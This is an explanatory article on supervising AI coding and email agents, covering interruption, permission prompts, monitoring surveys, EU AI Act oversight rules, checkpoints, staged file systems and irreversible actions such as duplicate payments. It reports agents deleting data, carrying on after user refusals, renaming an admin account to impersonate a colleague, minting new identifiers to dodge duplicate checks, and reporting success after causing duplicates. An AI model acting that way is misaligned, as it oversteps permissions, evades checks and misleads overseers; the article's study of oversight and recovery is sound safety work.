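Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent trashes 60 emails a minute and the user notices after one minute. If they need four more minutes to reach the computer and stop the agent, they lose 300 emails. If their first message stops the agent within ten seconds, they lose 70.

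Stopping an action does little to limit damage that happens all at once. The agent at PocketOS needed only one request to delete a database, and GitLab's engineer lost hundreds of gigabytes despite stopping the deletion almost immediately. Designers can give people more time to intervene by slowing the action down, as Amazon did after its outage. An email agent could trash twenty messages at a time and pause between batches, though this would also delay deletions the user wants.

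The time users take to notice a problem may be the hardest part to reduce, because they don't watch all the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and few users will watch closely for that long.

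### Four forms of oversight

Monitoring is one of four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues identified in interviews with developers, according to Salerno and colleagues. The table applies all four to Yue's inbox.

| Form of oversight | What Yue could have done |
|---|---|
| Control in advance | Give the agent read-only access to her mail |
| Planning together | Approve a list of messages before the agent could delete any |
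| Monitoring in real time | Watch the agent and stop it |
| Review afterwards | Check the trash for messages she wanted to keep |

Yue tried to plan with the agent, but her instruction was the only safeguard against it acting before she agreed. Read-only access would have enforced that limit, as it would have enforced Lemkin's freeze at Replit.

Developers combine these approaches. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% also said they let the agent run with little monitoring. At least 9% chose both that answer and interrupting or redirecting, so some apparently watch closely at times and hardly at all at others. Most said they paid more attention when the task was important or risky.

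### What the user can see

Permission prompts also show users what an agent is doing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found individual prompts easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing permissions. Another said they couldn't really tell what sub-agents (helpers that an agent delegates work to) were doing.

A harness can replace the prompts with a running account of the agent's work, but users may not read it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Others followed the account but couldn't use it to check what had happened. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with a new approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

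More than half of respondents (57.9%) wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. A log of tool calls could provide one without relying on the agent's own account, but a long list of commands is hard to follow live. Yue would have learned more from a line such as "140 messages moved to trash, 60 in the last minute" than from the commands in her chat.

### More freedom and more interruptions

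Anthropic's study used records of what people did in Claude Code, so it didn't rely on their memory. It predates the switch to auto mode as the default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

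Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was more skeptical and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners, but still in only 9% of turns. The rise in automatic approval could also mean that these users trust the agent more than they should because nothing terrible has happened to them yet.

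The published averages are consistent with either explanation. Suppose experienced users run 40% of their sessions automatically and never interrupt them, but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, they interrupt 9% of turns on average, even though nobody is supervising the automatic sessions.

Some of the increase may also come from how people correct the agent. A user who approves every action can redirect the agent at a permission prompt, while a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

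Users' reasons for interrupting an agent are only weak evidence that they monitor it for safety. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions for the study. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The five reasons Anthropic listed didn't include preventing a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

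A better test would measure how many dangerous actions people catch. Researchers could plant harmless imitations of such actions in automatically approved sessions, with users' general consent, and record who interrupts and how quickly. If experienced users caught more of them than beginners did on the same tasks, and in time to prevent harm, that would support the idea that experienced users monitor agents skillfully. If they interrupted often but missed the planted actions, that would suggest they trust the agent too much.

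Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help people who aren't watching, but only when the model detects its own uncertainty. Yue's agent had lost the instruction to wait, so nothing may have prompted it to ask.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

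Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Caper, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked how carefully developers reviewed agent-written code and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, so how carefully someone reviewed code was of little use in predicting how carefully they reviewed actions.

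This may be because reviewers can look at code on the screen for as long as they need, but have to predict what an action will do before approving it. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without close review.

The 61% figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because one kind of action out of seven was enough for a developer to be counted. For individual kinds, the share of all developers ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless.

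The survey offers some evidence on the two explanations of Anthropic's data. In it, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, so some may have been shifting their attention from approvals to monitoring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future research. They found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and found no sign that these developers used more safeguards to compensate. This is mild evidence of misplaced trust, but the survey didn't measure how well anyone was monitoring.

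Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warning developers about the dangers won't be enough, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

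### The mental cost of supervision

Supervising an agent can be tiring even when the agent saves work. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they hadn't written and keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues connect this to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people monitoring a system they no longer operate. The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching failures. A more reliable agent causes fewer accidents but may therefore make people worse at stopping the remaining ones.

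Multitasking adds to the problem. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand. Close supervision also reduces the benefit of having an agent. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study said that following the reasoning too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it.

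Both surveys rely on self-reports. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% believed they fully understood how agents behaved, although almost half of the interviewees had described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people tend to overestimate what they understand. More fundamentally, people can't report harmful actions they didn't notice.

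Usage records avoid errors of memory, but they don't show where people were looking. A user who watched the agent for twenty minutes and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who was away from the screen.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary coding agent or email assistant normally falls outside this category, unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

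These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

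A chat message that a model can ignore would hardly meet that standard. Even an enforced stop might not, because ending the agent's loop partway through a database change could leave the data inconsistent. The system would have to finish the change or reverse it before stopping.

The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the developers who knew about problems with agents were no more careful than the others about approving actions.

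Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against rules that would require this, saying they create friction without necessarily making people safer. The company benefits commercially when its agents need less approval, but the research on habituation supports its argument. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

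## Undo, checkpoints and staged changes

When nobody stops an agent in time, the user has to reverse what it did. The interface designer Aza Raskin argued in A List Apart in 2007 that designers should never use a warning when they could offer undo. A warning interrupts everyone who meant what they did in order to catch the few who didn't, and users click through it out of habit anyway. Undo takes no time from users whose action was right, and it lets users who were wrong to confirm an action reverse it later, such as by restoring a deleted folder when a colleague asks for it the next day.

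Raskin's model was Gmail, which deletes a message immediately and shows an undo link. If the user misses the link, the message is still in the trash. At the time, Google Calendar asked for confirmation instead and had no undo. Raskin sometimes deleted the wrong event and couldn't find out which one he had lost. He also rejected confirmations that make users type the name of the thing they are deleting, because people then concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they want to delete it.

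UXmatters' *Are You Sure Versus Undo Design and Technology* (2020) describes how one designer reached the same conclusion. He had built a confirmation into each row of a list, and the software ignored a second tap for a tenth of a second so that a double tap couldn't confirm a deletion. People told him they liked it, but some still deleted items by accident and others failed to complete deletions they wanted, though he gives no figures. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, went further and asked whether anyone had ever clicked No in a confirmation box. A few people do; Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

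Undo requires software to keep data that the user believes is gone, often by marking a record as deleted, hiding it and erasing it later. One reader of Raskin's article objected that this conflicts with privacy. Another replied that the software could tell users how long they have to change their minds. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to remove a password from a file, an older checkpoint may still contain it.

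### Removing one action from the middle

Suppose an agent makes three changes to a shop's website.

1. It adds a function called `total`, which calculates the price of an order.
2. It corrects a spelling error on the contact page.
3. It changes the invoice page to use `total`.

Linear undo reverses actions in order, starting with the latest. *Reflections on Undo* traces one of the most influential accounts of it to Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984), who described three lists. The user history records everything the user did. The active script contains the actions that produced the current state, here 1, 2 and 3. The pending script contains actions the user has undone and could still redo. Each undo moves the last action from the active script to the pending one, so removing change 1 means undoing all three. The user has to correct the spelling again by hand, because redo would bring back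 change 1 first.

This is wasteful but fairly safe, since every state that linear undo restores is one the website has already been in.

Selective undo removes one action and leaves the later ones in place. *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (Berlage, 1994) proposed undoing a single command in the current state, provided that this is meaningful there. The mechanism uses only that command and the current state, not the changes made in between. Removing change 2 this way brings back the spelling error and affects nothing else. Removing change 1 deletes `total`, but the invoice page still uses it and stops working. The website is then in a new state that nobody has tested.

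Software can prevent this only if its definition of "meaningful" covers the link between the two changes. Git's form of selective undo, `git revert`, works on lines of text. If the function and the invoice page are in different files, Git removes the function without reporting a conflict. A test might reveal the fault, or a customer who can't get an invoice might report it to the shop.

### What Git does and doesn't save

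Git saves a version of the project with each commit. Users can return to any commit, compare it with the current files, or retrieve a single file from it. Anthropic relies on this protection when it lets most project edits skip auto mode's reviewer.

Changes made since the last commit have no such protection, and neither do untracked files, which are usually new files that nobody has added to Git yet. Programmers also tell Git to ignore certain files, which Zhong and colleagues point out are often sensitive or large. There are good reasons to leave these out. Committing a file of passwords, for example, would share it with everyone who can read the repository. But some of the files that are hardest to replace therefore have no saved version. Git also doesn't save files outside the project folder.

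Git's history is also at risk because it sits in the project's `.git` folder, which an agent with shell access can delete or overwrite. A copy on a server will survive this unless the agent also has permission to rewrite that copy, for instance with a force push.

Users can partly protect their work by committing it before they start the agent and pushing it to a server whose history the agent can't change. Files that Git ignores still need an ordinary backup. Zhong and colleagues considered extending Git to every file an agent can access, but scanning all those files and storing copies of the changed ones would be slow. Git also records files only when someone runs it, so if one command creates a useful file and the next destroys it, the file never appears in the history.

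### YoloFS step by step

One of Raskin's readers suggested that software could work like an online shop, collecting the user's changes in a basket and making none of them until checkout. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, does this with an agent's changes to files. If the agent runs `make package` to bundle a program for release, and the script also deletes the source code, the deletion isn't made until the user approves it.

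1. **Staging.** YoloFS leaves the real files as they are and keeps the changes in a separate store. When the script edits a file, it edits a copy. When it deletes one, YoloFS notes that the file should look absent. The script and the agent see the project as it would be after the changes.
2. **Snapshot.** When the command ends, YoloFS saves the staged state and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
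3. **Travel.** The agent sees that the source code is missing and returns to the snapshot from before the command. YoloFS keeps the abandoned state, so the agent can go forward again if returning was the error.
4. **Commit.** At the end, the user reviews the overall changes, along with any file access that YoloFS blocked or asked about. The user can commit the changes to the real files, discard them or leave them staged. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to commit.

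Caper also runs commands before they are judged, but it needs a reviewer's decision after each one. YoloFS lets the agent make the decisions along the way and leaves the user a single decision at the end.

The researchers tested this on the eleven small projects with hidden damage, where Claude Code had let the damage happen ten times. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. When the supposed code checker deleted two files, Claude Code said this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the earlier snapshot.

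Claude Code accepted the damage in the other three cases because the changes seemed to fit the task. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code took for normal deployment behaviour. An installer replaced the project's settings and credentials with defaults, which Claude Code considered "safe and expected". The third changed two configuration files. None of these changes reached the real files, because YoloFS was still holding them for the user. But the researchers didn't test whether people would reject changes that had looked reasonable to the agent.

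The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so two missing files stood out. They would be much harder to notice after a build that changes thousands of files.

In a second test, the agents carried out 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, moving or deleting a file. The researchers counted how often an agent had to wait for the user's permission.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Average interactions per task |
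|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interactions with the user without reducing its success rate. Codex did just as well by running commands in its sandbox and asking only when a command had to leave it, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is that it can show and reverse a command's effects. The interaction count excludes the final review because the agent has finished by then. The researchers used a version of Claude Code from before auto mode became the default, so the current version would probably ask less often than the table suggests.

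YoloFS requires Linux, and users have to run the agent's commands through a new file system. Most people are more likely to use the checkpoints that come with their coding tool.

### Checkpoints in current products

These features are convenient, but they cover different things. The table relies on the vendors' descriptions of how the features should work, not on tests of them.

| Product | What a checkpoint covers | Limits |
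|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools | Misses most changes made by shell commands |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the project | Misses the user's own edits |
| Kiro | The project and the conversation | The command-line version misses files outside the working folder |
| Replit | Code, other project files, the conversation and connected databases | Restoring a database removes records added since the checkpoint |
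| Tabnine | Project files and the conversation | Off until the user enables it |

The gap in Claude Code matters most because an agent can do the most damage with one instruction in the shell. Anthropic's documentation warns that rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands. If the agent deletes the wrong files by running `rm` with a stray space, the checkpoint won't bring them back. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes a partial exception in the company's toolkit for building agents, where a rewind can undo a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had already modified that file in the main conversation. Edits by sub-agents aren't covered. To predict what a rewind will restore, a user would have to know which tools changed each file and in what order.

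Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes the widest coverage, including the connected databases that Lemkin needed to restore. Tabnine, another coding assistant, uses Git to make its snapshots. If Git isn't installed, it makes none and displays no error, so a user could turn the feature on and discover only after an accident that it had never worked. GitLab's backups also failed without anyone noticing.

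Users can also return to a checkpoint by mistake and then need to undo the undo. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) describes this problem in Microsoft Word 6, which could undo up to 100 commands. A user scrolls too far down the undo list and goes back to a blank page. Redo would restore the document, but if the user brushes the space bar on the way to the redo button, Word treats the space as a new edit and discards the redo list, so the whole document is lost. The paper suggests asking for confirmation after a large undo.

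Thirty years later, a user of Cursor reported a similar loss in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* (2025). The on-screen message read "you can always undo this later", but the user found no way to do so. This is a single report about a version from August 2025, and Cursor may have fixed the fault since. According to a later forum thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option* (2026), agents running in Cursor's cloud or in the background have no restore button, by design. In its documentation, Cursor tells users to rely on Git for permanent history.

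### Restoring what the agent believes

Restoring the files isn't always enough, because the agent also works from the conversation so far. Suppose it repairs a configuration file at step 20 and the user then returns the project to step 10. If the conversation isn't rewound too, the agent may continue as though the file were still repaired. *Checkpoints*, from the documentation for Amazon's coding tool Kiro, describes a restore that rewinds the project and the conversation together. This prevents that mistake, but it also removes the record of why the first attempt failed, so the agent may try the same thing again.

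Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tried to avoid both problems. Their system saves the files and the conversation each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what it has learned, such as which explanations it has ruled out. AgentRewind then restores the files and the conversation to that checkpoint and adds the note to the conversation.

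The researchers wrote 82 long engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements, and used them to compare four strategies with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. An agent could continue from where it was, start again with notes from earlier attempts, continue while a safety model reviewed each action, or use AgentRewind. AgentRewind completed the most assignments with both models. With GPT-5.4, the safety review did markedly worse than continuing without review, and with GPT-5.4 mini it did about the same.

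This is evidence that going back helps agents finish difficult work, but it is weaker evidence that it helps them recover from accidents. After each submission, the test reported the first requirement the agent had failed, so the agent had a reliable sign that something was wrong. In the three YoloFS projects where Claude Code accepted the damage, it had no such sign and so no reason to go back.

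Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, criticise AgentRewind for relying mainly on the agent to start a recovery. In their system, a second model also reviews the work at intervals, more often when the work seems to be going badly. It then looks for the latest checkpoint before the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. They also object that a note kept after a rewind can contain claims that are no longer true. "The installer needs version 3" is still true after a rewind, but "I have installed version 3" isn't, so their system stores general facts separately from claims about the current state. The system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

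Some of what a rollback leaves behind is harder to see. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that the server running a model can save time by keeping internal data about text it has already processed. In an audit they cite, data from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the text. Rebuilding the data fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps this data after a rollback.

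### Late discoveries and other people's work

Undo works best when users notice the damage quickly, as most did in the public reports of file misuse. But some damage is easy to overlook. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test also removes the error message, so the project looks healthier.

Suppose the agent deletes the test on Monday and the user finds out on Friday. Returning to Monday's checkpoint would discard four days of work. Reversing only Monday's change may break something that came later, as in the invoice example. The best option is often to restore just the missing file from the old version, which is possible only if that version still exists. Kiro's command-line tool deletes its checkpoints when the session ends, and Cursor clears its own automatically, so a user of either tool might have to recover the test from Git.

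Restoring a checkpoint can also erase changes that other people have made since. If a company restores Monday's copy of its booking database, it loses every booking customers made after the copy was saved. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, outsiders have acted on the changed state, so exact restoration is no longer possible.

Designers of shared editors faced this problem decades ago. When two people write in one document, the last action may be a colleague's, and a simple undo would reverse it. Prakash and Knister's *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994) describes a way for users to choose which actions to undo by who performed them, where in the document, or when. This protects the colleague's work elsewhere in the document, but if the colleague has since rewritten the same paragraph, somebody still has to decide which version to keep.

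Staging can also lead to conflicts with the user's own edits. While the agent's changes wait, the user may edit one of the same files, and the agent's copy then lacks that edit. Such conflicts become more likely the longer changes stay staged. YoloFS can keep several agents' changes separate, but Zhong and colleagues leave combining conflicting changes to other systems.

### One large decision at the end

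Staging replaces many small approvals with one large one, which users may also skim. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took about 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, which is more than anyone could review. A list of net changes is shorter than a log of commands because it leaves out temporary files and edits that the agent later reversed, but it can still be too long to read.

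Habituation is also a risk, since a user who has never found anything harmful in the list may stop opening it. The damage still listed will often look reasonable, because a capable agent has already reversed the obvious cases.

The review would be more helpful if it showed deleted files first, then changes outside the project and changes to files that Git ignores, because those are the hardest to recover. Shorter sessions would keep the list manageable but interrupt the user more often.

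Undo could also remain available after a commit. YoloFS writes the changes to the real files when they are committed, so the user then needs Git or another backup to recover the old versions. A system could keep the replaced files for another week, much as Gmail keeps a trash folder for people who miss the undo link.

### Whether undo makes people careless

Vendors present checkpoints as a way to free users from controlling the tool closely. Kiro's *Never lose your way* tells users that "instead of carefully controlling every step Kiro takes", they can focus on the bigger picture. If undo works, this is sensible, because care takes time and is worth less when errors are easy to fix. The danger is that people relax and then make an error that undo can't reverse.

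Dix and colleagues saw this danger in Word 5.1, where undo nearly always worked but switching to the outline view disabled it. They argued that users who come to trust undo will take more risks, and so will suffer some permanent losses they would have avoided without it. They supported this with examples, not an experiment.

*Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999) provides the closest experimental evidence. In one experiment, people solving a sliding puzzle planned more and found shorter solutions when only the undo command took more effort to use. In two further experiments, including one with a task resembling office work, a delay after every action had the same effect. So people seem to think ahead less when undo is easy. But the researchers measured planning and the length of solutions, and nobody can permanently lose anything in a puzzle, so the results don't show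 that easy undo leads to more damage.

A little arithmetic shows how much carelessness it would take. Suppose a user without undo would make *n* harmful errors, all of them permanent. With undo they make *m* times as many, but undo reverses a share *u* of them. The number of permanent errors is then:

*n* × *m* × (1 − *u*)

If undo reverses a fraction *u* of errors but leads users to make *m* times as many, it reduces permanent errors as long as *m* is less than 1 ÷ (1 − *u*). If it reverses 99% of errors, users would have to make more than a hundred times as many to end up worse off, which seems unlikely. If it reverses only half, they would be worse off with slightly more than twice as many. The calculation assumes that the extra errors are as easy to reverse as the others. They could be easier to reverse if users know what undo covers and take their risks there, or harder if users rely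 on undo where it doesn't work.

The objection that undo makes users careless is therefore weak when undo covers nearly everything, but more serious when checkpoints miss most shell commands. Harnesses could reduce the risk by marking, in the list of checkpoints, each step that a rewind can't fully reverse, so that users know about it before the next command.

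## Actions that cannot be undone

A harness can rewind only what it saved in a checkpoint, usually some files and the conversation. If the agent has sent a request to another company's servers, rewinding does not undo the effects there, because the checkpoint contains no copy of that company's records and does not give the user permission to change them.

Deleting a sent email from the sender's mailbox leaves the recipient's copy in place. A payment puts money in somebody else's account, and the bank may need that person's consent to take it back. If an agent posts a password in a public chat, rewinding removes it from the agent's conversation, but anyone who read it may still remember it. If an agent deletes data on a remote server, restoring the project folder does not bring back the data, though it may bring back the script that deleted it.

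Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint can leave its changes to other systems in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for an answer. Rewinding the agent would leave the account renamed and the message sent.

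Restoring an agent's state can also fail when nothing outside the agent has changed. The same researchers used a language model to analyse 95 other failed runs. It classified 35 as failures where restoring the agent's state alone would have been enough, and 56 as failures caused by a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### Paying a bill twice

Repeating a step is harmless if it only edits a restored file, but it can be expensive if the step is a payment. The following example adapts one from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

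1. A user asks an agent to pay a $500 bill, and the harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up the reference number A17 and sends the bank a request. The bank pays $500.
3. The agent asks another service for a receipt. The reply is garbled, and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, so the agent's conversation now ends before the payment.
5. The agent sees an unpaid bill, makes up the reference number B42 and sends a new request. The bank has no record of B42, so it pays another $500.

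The bank's duplicate protection would have recognised a second request numbered A17, but it relies on a program repeating its request exactly. A language model writes the request again from scratch and has no memory of the number it used before.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a checkpoint restore and in none of the ten runs without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also found complaints about repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would run only once.

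### How a fixed identifier prevents the second payment

The solution is to choose the identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, once and store it where a restore can't erase it. In the example, the harness could assign the identifier "bill-0093" when the user asks for the payment, and attach it to every attempt. When the agent asks to pay the bill again after the restore, the harness sends the same identifier, and the bank returns the result of the earlier payment without moving any money.

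Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking whether a bill has been paid before trying again isn't always enough to ensure that it is paid exactly once. Suppose a payment request gets no reply and the bank's records show no payment. The request may have been lost, in which case the bill stays unpaid unless the agent tries again, or it may still be on its way, in which case trying again could pay the bill twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the agent uses the same identifier for every attempt, it can safely try again in either case, provided that the bank acts on each identifier only once.

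Li, who works at Microsoft, tested nine models from Microsoft and four other companies on simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost never repeated the action (0.5% of cases), because they first checked whether it had gone through. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of cases. In a related test with four of the models, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% once every service accepted identifiers. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the identifier off the first request or changed it on the second. Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they caused one.

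Real services may be less dependable than the simulated ones. For example, the payment company Stripe may discard identifiers after 24 hours, so a restore a week later could still cause a second payment.

### Who should choose the identifier

An agent is a poor choice for assigning identifiers to its own actions, because it may not detect that it is repeating one. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a small model label its own actions in 17 recoveries. Three times, the software detected that the model was repeating completed work and reported a conflict. Each time, the model avoided the conflict by creating a new identifier.

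Software can instead calculate the identifier from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. This works if the model sends the same request again soon afterwards. But if the model rewords the payment note, the identifier changes and the bank pays twice. A user who wants to send two identical payments could also find that the second never goes out. Trofimov and Novikov applied similar matching to recorded runs. It would have caught every harmful action in about half of the 30 damaging recoveries they examined. In 30 runs, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it.

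The safest approach is probably for the harness to keep a record that the agent can't change, linking every attempt to the decision behind it. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, use the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The school approves the purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to consider another supplier. After an ordinary restore, it might ask for approval again or pay both suppliers. The harness's record would still show that the school has approved one purchase and that the agent has already committed the money.

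A plain log of requests doesn't show whether two requests to "approve a laptop" refer to one laptop or two. The researchers prove that software can't always make the right decision without knowing which purchase each request belongs to. They checked their method with formal proofs and small tests, but not with agents doing real shopping.

Identifiers also prevent only repeated actions. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that the agent's attempt to recover caused lasting harm in about a quarter of such cases (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an action, but the others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In three runs, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task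 began. Nearly all the cases came from one simulated shopping app, and few involved models from 2026, so the rate may differ for current agents.

### Sagas and the limits of compensation

When an action has gone wrong, the usual remedy is to use compensating actions. *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, gave database designers a systematic way to use them. A saga divides a long piece of work into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, an agent might book a flight and then a hotel, but find that no rental car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, so the traveller isn't left with a partly booked trip.

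Several recent agent systems use this idea, and *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, keeps a list of its actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

A compensating action can fail, just as the original can, or it can compensate for the wrong thing. If the agent isn't sure whether the hotel booking went through, it could cancel a different booking the traveller made last month. Trofimov and Novikov warn that compensation requires knowing which changes took effect, and agents recovering from an error often don't know.

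Even successful compensation doesn't undo every effect of a mistake. If the duplicate payment empties the user's account on the day the rent is due, a refund three days later doesn't undo the late fee or the landlord's annoyance. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later corrects it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". Similarly, an apology for a rude email may repair the relationship, but the recipient still remembers the email.

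How far a leak can be remedied depends on whether the secret can be changed, which is possible for a password but not for a medical diagnosis. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless, although anyone who used it in the meantime may have copied other data.

### Building in a way back

Designers can avoid relying on compensation by putting some time or a missing permission between a request and its permanent effect.

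**Delayed sending** holds a message for a while before it goes out. Gmail lets users cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, which suits people who notice a wrong address just after pressing Send. Such a short delay rarely helps when an agent sends a message while the user is asleep. The delay would have to last until someone is likely to check the message, but a delay of several hours makes the agent useless for urgent messages. A harness could hold messages to strangers until morning and send replies to close colleagues immediately.

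**Soft deletion** hides data and erases it only after a recovery period. PocketOS lost its database for a weekend partly because its host applied this to deletions made on its dashboard but not to those made by programs. The protection is also weak if the agent can skip the recovery period. Amazon's Secrets Manager, which stores passwords, normally keeps a deleted secret for 7 to 30 days, during which nobody can create another with the same name, but it also has an option to delete the secret immediately. An agent trying to reuse the name has a good reason to choose that option, so the user should not give the agent permission to use it.

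**Draft states** let an agent prepare an action without completing it. For instance, a shop can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it only when the goods are ready, or release it if the order was wrong. Drafts protect the user only if the agent lacks permission to complete them. Gmail's standard permission for programs that write drafts also lets them send email, so a harness meant to allow only drafts has to block sending separately.

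**Separate backups** protect data when an agent's credentials can delete the original. The simplest way is to keep copies in another account, where those credentials don't work. A storage service can also lock the copies. In the strictest mode of Amazon S3's Object Lock, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a protected copy before a chosen date without closing the whole account. The owner has to pay to store the copy until then, even if it turns out to contain something they want to erase.

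### How little research covers recovery

Researchers have paid much more attention to what agents remember than to how they recover. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 included a rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored information had become corrupted.

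The 27 works include systems that correct an agent's memory, reverse part of a task, or deal with effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues don't give a separate number for the last group, but say it is even rarer. The count of 27 is approximate. When two coders labelled a sample of the works, at least one saw a rollback mechanism in 19, but both saw one in only 11.

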